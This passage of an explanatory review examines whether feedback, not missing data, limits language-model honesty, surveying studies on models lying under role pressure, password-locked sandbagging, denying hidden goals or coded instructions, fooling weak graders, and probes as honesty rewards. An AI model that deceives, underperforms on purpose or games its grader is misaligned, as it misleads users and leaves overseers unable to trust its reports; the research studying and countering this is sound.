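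After GPT-4o answered, the researchers asked it to step out of its role and say whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where the benchmark had judged it honest or lying. In most of the cases marked as lies, the right answer was therefore available to the model shortly afterwards, which is better evidence of unreported knowledge than any probe result so far. It is weaker evidence about what raters reward, because many of the prompts practically call for the falsehood. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request may be following instructions, and its training may have rewarded obedience more than flattery.

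Larger models were more accurate but less honest, though the fall in honesty may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so an example counts as honest if the model has no consistent belief. A model that gives three different answers to the neutral question can't be counted as lying about it. Ren and colleagues report that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, and that alone would make small models look more honest. But there is no sign that scale solves the problem, and the large differences between big models suggest that developers' post-training choices matter a great deal.

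Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama 2 models lie less without adding facts, and neither came close to eliminating the lies. Instructing the models to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the models to move their hidden states towards those they had under an honesty instruction raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

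### A wrong answer key

Feedback can also teach a falsehood by mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a training episode in which the model calculated the area of a triangle. Its working led to 24, and it stated that answer several times. But it also kept writing 48, wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and finally submitted 48 directly below a line of algebra that gave 24.

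The correct area is 24, but the answer key was wrong, so training had given the model a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often saw this kind of wavering, which it calls "answer thrashing", on problems with incorrect reward labels.

Internal evidence supports this explanation. Anthropic traced the answer to a feature (a pattern in the model's activations) that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes activations in words, produced a description for one token in the problem indicating that the standard answer was 48. The model had apparently memorised the rewarded answer and also worked out the correct one.

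This is an unusually direct case of feedback causing a misstatement, because the model wrote out the correct result itself. But the faulty label could be called bad data, since somebody could have corrected it without changing how training works. It is also unclear which number the model represented as true, since it had one from its algebra and another from memory. Anthropic didn't see such episodes in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect them to be common outside training.

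### How far these cases carry over to ordinary errors

None of these studies measures how many everyday factual errors are misreports, because their rates apply only to the situations they tested. Liang and colleagues designed a shop where the truth disappoints the customer, Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that create a reason to lie, and Chen and colleagues kept only the questions where the user's opinion changed the model's answer.

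The shop result gives reason to expect misreporting mainly on questions where people hope for a certain answer, such as whether a symptom is harmless or a business plan is sound. A customer would rather hear that the cheap product has the feature, so rewarding satisfaction favours that falsehood. But nobody hopes to hear that BMW makes the Volvo B58. A rater who can't check the answer might prefer a confident reply to "I don't know", but would have no reason to prefer "BMW" to "Volvo Buses". Such feedback could explain why Gemma gives an answer at all, but not why that answer is wrong.

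The closest evidence on ordinary questions comes from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024). Li and colleagues trained four base models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. This is probably a relative figure, since they also describe the drop as slight. The same training raised the share of stereotypes about groups of people that the models agreed with from under 40% to over 80%, which Li and colleagues suggest is a form of sycophancy.

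Most of both changes came from supervised fine-tuning on the answers people preferred, before any optimisation for their ratings, so the result is better evidence that post-training in general does damage than that rewards do. Models this small may also score little better than chance on a test with four or five options. The effect isn't universal, since InstructGPT did slightly better than GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA questions that call for written answers.

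Overstated confidence probably does carry over. When the shop's list didn't specify a feature, the assistant had no information and usually said "yes" anyway. A model asked an ordinary question about an obscure fact is in much the same position. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often. Such a model misstates how sure it is, and better feedback could correct that even where the model lacks the fact.

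## What happens to honesty when feedback rewards accurate reporting

If feedback limits honesty, changing the feedback should make a model more honest even without new facts. Researchers can test this by rewarding a finished model for accurate reporting, then asking it questions that weren't in the training set. The rewards can't contain the answers to those questions, so any improvement must come from something the model already had.

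Headline scores tend to combine several kinds of improvement. The model might give more correct answers, give fewer wrong answers because it now says "I don't know", or give the same answers with a better estimate of how likely each one is to be right. Any of these would be progress in honesty, but only an increase in correct answers suggests that the model had facts it was failing to state.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

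Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards. One gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

Training again reinforces the answers to a question that score above their average. Suppose four attempts produce two wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the right-or-wrong reward all four score −1, so training reinforces none of them. Under the three-way reward the abstentions score 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so training reinforces them. If the attempts instead produce three correct answers and one abstention, the abstention is below the average of 0.75. The three-way reward therefore encourages abstaining on questions the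 model can't answer and discourages it on questions the model usually gets right.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They also fine-tuned both models on example answers in two ways. For the first, they used only correct answers. For the second, called R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none of the samples was correct.

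The table gives Llama's average percentages over the four test sets when it had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 25 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37 |
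| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 37 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60 |

With the three-way reward, Llama's wrong answers fell by about 33 percentage points, and abstentions replaced nearly all of them. Its correct answers fell by one point. These results show no sign that Llama represented facts it had not been reporting. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

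Llama's abstentions were well placed, though. If it had declined the same number of extra questions at random, the share of questions it answered correctly would have fallen by about 13 points instead of one. So Llama must have had some usable sign of which answers were likely to be wrong, which it mostly didn't use before training. R-Tuning made it abstain almost as often, but the share of its remaining answers that were correct didn't improve. The reward seems to have taught Llama to use that sign, while R-Tuning's fixed list of "unknown" questions did not.

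The right-or-wrong reward raised the share of all questions that Llama answered correctly by almost 5 points. Llama also stopped abstaining altogether, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed about the same. The simplest explanation is that it now guesses on questions it used to decline and gets some of them right, rather than that it now reports knowledge it had been withholding.

The figures in the paper's abstract come from a different setting, in which the model receives search results with each question. On CRAG, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model may have gained the extra correct answers by reading the search results better, so they are weak evidence about the facts stored in the model.

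### When abstaining pays too well

With documents supplied, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers on CRAG by another 4 points, but also reduced correct answers by 6 points. The effect can be much larger in smaller models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with an added "I don't know" option.

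With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but its correct ones fell from 65.4% to 48.0%. Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, abstained on 78% of questions when the reward was 0 and on every question when it was 0.3. (The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between runs mean little.)

Granite's behaviour is more rational than it looks. Before training, it was right on slightly less than half of the questions it attempted. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, such a model loses points on average by answering, unless it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen was right about 71% of the time, so it would still have gained points on average by answering everything. The same reward can therefore make one model sensibly cautious and another nearly silent.

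A model can also collapse into abstaining because of which questions affect its training. *KARL* (2026) reports that, under a fixed three-way reward, what a model learns about abstaining comes mostly from groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores better in these groups. KARL therefore trains in two stages. The first uses a right-or-wrong reward so that the model explores what it can answer, and the second adds the incentive to abstain.

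Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem on difficult mathematics. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and after training it never abstained. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems.

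Once a model abstains in every attempt, all its attempts score the same, so the reward no longer changes its behaviour. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically and proposes a fix similar to an earlier idea, in which the model always answers but is rewarded for stating its confidence accurately.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, and then write down a number *q* for how likely the answer was to be right. The reward is

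reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence, but only −0.01 with 10%.

One might worry that a model would score well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. The formula prevents this. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best *q* to state is p itself, and the expected reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and being candid about its chances. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, doesn't guarantee this. Under that rule, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, and a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence would earn 0. In a small artificial task where the model had to predict random draws,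 training with the logarithmic rule did reduce accuracy to zero. (On real questions it lowered accuracy only slightly.)

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested the model on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so a model that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

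| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct on HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error | Correct on other sets (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward for accuracy and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Both rewards raised accuracy on HotpotQA by over 20 points. The task supplies paragraphs to read, and accuracy hardly changed elsewhere, so the model probably became better at this task rather than at recalling facts. The two rewards differed almost entirely in their effect on stated confidence. After training with the reward for correctness alone, the model stated 90 to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50). The calibration reward raised the AUC to 0.69.

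Some of that information was already in the model's outputs. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the right-or-wrong model gave to the words of its answer had an AUC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence that the other model learned to state. The probabilities were much too high, but they ranked the answers usefully. The reward may therefore have taught the model to state what its output probabilities already showed, at least on this dataset. On the other six sets, the trained confidence did better than the probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), so the reward seems to have added something there.

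When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only on right-or-wrong feedback to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for calibration reached 0.09 even without the analysis. This is good evidence that feedback limits how accurately models report their confidence.

When the researchers rewarded only calibration and not correctness, the model soon wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The model rewarded for both still gave high confidence to several contradictory answers on unfamiliar questions.

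### Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

The experiments so far use questions that the models might be unable to answer. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares methods in five settings where the researchers had evidence that the model had the information. The settings were built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

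| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it has the information |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | States a falsehood that suits its assigned role | It states the truth without the pressure |
| Harm pressure | Picks the wrong option when the user hints at a harmful purpose | It picks the right one when asked neutrally |
| Password lock | Solves mathematics problems badly | It solves them well if the prompt contains a password |
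| Secret side constraint | Denies having received a coded instruction | It follows the instruction |
| Auditing game | Denies a hidden goal that it learned in training | Some unusual prompts lead it to reveal the goal |

The researchers did not let any method use labelled examples from these settings, because in practice people most need an honest model where they can't check its answers. This rule also makes the results relevant to whether data limits honesty, since a method that is not given the right answers can't have taught them to the model.

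In the best training method, the researchers fine-tuned each test model on honest replies to questions about system prompts that encourage deception. Claude wrote about 10,000 of these prompts, including one that told a car-repair assistant to play down safety problems. The training raised the average share of honest responses across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that announces an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as computer code and ordinary web text, raised honesty much less, so the gain didn't come merely from disrupting a fragile habit of lying.

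Scores varied widely around the average. The combined method reached about 80% or more on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint, and recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance on the password task. The MASK result is less surprising because the training examples resembled MASK. In the auditing game, fine-tuning achieved 36% honesty and prompting only 10%. It is less clear how much information the model has about its own goal in that game, so the highest possible score is unknown.

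Methods that work on the model's hidden states did worse. Steering along an honesty direction helped less than fine-tuning, and adding random noise to the activations helped only with the password lock. For detecting lies, Wang and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.82 by showing a model its own earlier statement and asking whether anything in it was false. Fine-tuning the model for honesty first raised this to 0.88, while steering it gave only 0.54. The team stopped working on linear probes after they did poorly in early tests. A setup that had given an AUC of 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B gave about 0.70 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 0.82 if the probe read only the last token.

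These results weaken the case for probes as the main way to find out what a model knows. In most of these settings, asking again in a separate conversation was a good way to catch a falsehood, even one the model had learned to tell. The results don't settle how well probes or steering can work, because the steering vector came from a single pair of prompts and the researchers warn that some of these methods might do better with more work. An internal feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku did detect every lie under harm pressure.

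For harm pressure and the password lock, greater honesty means more correct answers with no facts added, which is the kind of improvement the feedback view predicts. But Wang and colleagues chose questions that the model could answer under other conditions. In two of the three settings with a specially trained model, the model had also been trained to deny what it knew. The experiment shows that training can undo misreporting, but it doesn't measure how much misreporting there is among ordinary errors. The method also trained the model to imitate honest examples instead of rewarding it for honesty.

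### Training a model to confess

A reward for honesty competes with rewards for other qualities, such as helpfulness and style. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate them. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its normal answer, it receives a further message requesting a confession. The model then lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

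In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't keep to the required lengths.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage is of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke them. That share would be about 9% if the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The published average isn't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

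In a second experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions, so that the trained model could fool the grader on either. The answers got worse while the grader rated them better, but the confessions became more accurate as training continued. OpenAI attributes this to telling the truth usually being easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge, so even a poor reward for honesty can make a model more honest if no other incentive works against it.

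Confessions don't improve the first answer, and OpenAI says that they expose bad behaviour without preventing it. In almost all the cases where confessions failed, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. For example, a model that believes BMW makes a Volvo bus wouldn't know to report that claim as an error.

### Using the model's own confidence as feedback

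All these rewards need a person or another model to judge the output. In principle, the feedback could come from inside the model. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues turned a model's confidence into preference labels. The model wrote several texts on the same subject. The researchers split each text into claims, turned each claim into a question and asked the model that question many times. If it kept giving the same answer, they counted it as confident. When comparing two texts, they labelled the one with the higher average confidence as preferred, and they trained the model on those preferences.

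This version of the method uses no reference work, so it is about as pure a test as one could design of changing the feedback without adding facts. But because it rewards consistency, it also rewards a false claim that the model makes every time, such as that Salieri killed Mozart. A model can also improve its score by writing about things it is less likely to get wrong, which reduces errors without getting it to express more of what it knows.

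### How a probe's score becomes a reward

Probes offer another internal signal. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to train Gemma 3 12B at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Gemma writes long answers to questions about biology, law, history and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the checkable claims and looks them up on the web.
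2. Using those verdicts as labels, the researchers train two probes on Gemma's hidden states. One finds claims in a text and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides in a separate conversation whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes a suitable passage.
4. Gemini grades many such passages. Two further probes learn to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
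5. During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each new passage. The relevant probe turns the copy's hidden states into a probability that the passage deals properly with the error.
6. The researchers multiply this probability by ratings for readability and relevance. The product is the reward, and training reinforces the passages that earn more of it.

For example, if the probe gives a correction 0.8 and the two ratings are 1 and 0.5, the reward is 0.4. Scoring passages this way for 300 training steps cost about \$3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about \$344,000.

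Gemma hallucinated 58% less, but most of this reduction depends on running the probes while it writes. Of the 58 points, 13 come from passages that resolve a flagged error. Another 35 come from Gemma making fewer mistakes after these passages are inserted into the text. The remaining 10 come from the trained model by itself. The original Gemma, with the probes and insertions but no training, hallucinated about 31% less.

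The 10 points are the most relevant to stored knowledge. They can't come from saying less, because the trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6). But the number of claims doesn't show whether the model replaced false claims with true ones it already had or moved to easier claims.

The probes detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma then properly corrected 22% of those and retracted 36%. Overall, it corrected about 12% of its hallucinations and retracted 20%, with the rest missed or badly handled. Gemma was more often able to retract a flagged claim than to correct it, even though the training aimed for three corrections to every two retractions.

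The experiment also provides some evidence of hidden knowledge. Prasad and colleagues took 256 passages per error from the untrained Gemma and chose the best, once with the reward probes and once by asking Gemma to grade its own passages from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. So Gemma's hidden states contained information about the quality of its passages that its grades didn't express. As in earlier comparisons, though, the probes had learned from labelled examples, while Gemma had only a prompt.

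Cundy and Gleave warned in 2025 that a model trained against a detector may learn to satisfy the detector instead of becoming honest. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by reading the hidden states of the frozen copy, which training can't alter. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probe, but they saw no sign that it did. Scores on Gemini's independent checks improved along with the reward, and the probes worked equally well on the trained model. They leave open whether longer training would change that.

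### The reply from the data side

Nearly all these results are compatible with the view that data is the real limit. Llama gave slightly fewer correct answers after training with the three-way reward. The calibration reward changed Qwen's statements about its answers much more than the answers themselves. Even with a probe flagging its errors, Gemma retracted more claims than it corrected. On this view, better feedback trains models to report that they lack facts, but only more data or better retrieval can supply those facts.

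The best counterexample is Yang and colleagues' finding that rewarding correct answers improves factual recall even without reasoning. But the size of the gain may depend on the starting point. Their Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, while Wei and colleagues' version of the same model started at 43.9% and rose only to 47.4% with a right-or-wrong reward. The two teams used different prompts and graders, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But perhaps a better prompt had already given Wei and colleagues' model much of the recall that Yang and colleagues' model gained through training.

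Training questions might also teach a model new facts that help on the test. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) addresses this by training on rare facts and testing on common facts that involve different relations. For example, one might train on the record labels of obscure musicians and test on the birthplaces of famous people. The paper reports that models then produced common facts that they previously could not. The training questions didn't contain those facts, so this is evidence of better access to stored knowledge. The result fits the retrieval view at least as well as the view that models had the answers and weren't reporting them.

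Training itself sometimes causes misreporting. Damani and colleagues found that one of their models, after training on mathematics, often reached the right answer to a non-mathematical question in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short warning to the prompt raised its accuracy on other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%. The six-point gain reflects answers the model had previously failed to report because of a formatting habit, rather than a tendency to please users.

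The data side's other argument is that a reward can't directly reinforce an answer the model never gives. This sampling limit matters more when training for abstention, which uses the same samples to decide what a model doesn't know. *REIN* (2026) treats a question as within a model's knowledge if at least one of several attempts is correct, and penalises abstaining on it. According to the paper, a question that fails this test may still concern a fact in the parameters, because the result depends on the model's current state, the number of attempts and the sampling settings.

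The question about the Volvo B58 shows how much the number of attempts can affect what training rewards. Gemma gave "Volvo", which also counts as correct, a probability of about 1.2%. With eight attempts, all would be wrong about 90% of the time, and training would then favour "I don't know". With 256 attempts, at least one would be right about 95% of the time, and training would treat the same fact as one Gemma knows and should state.
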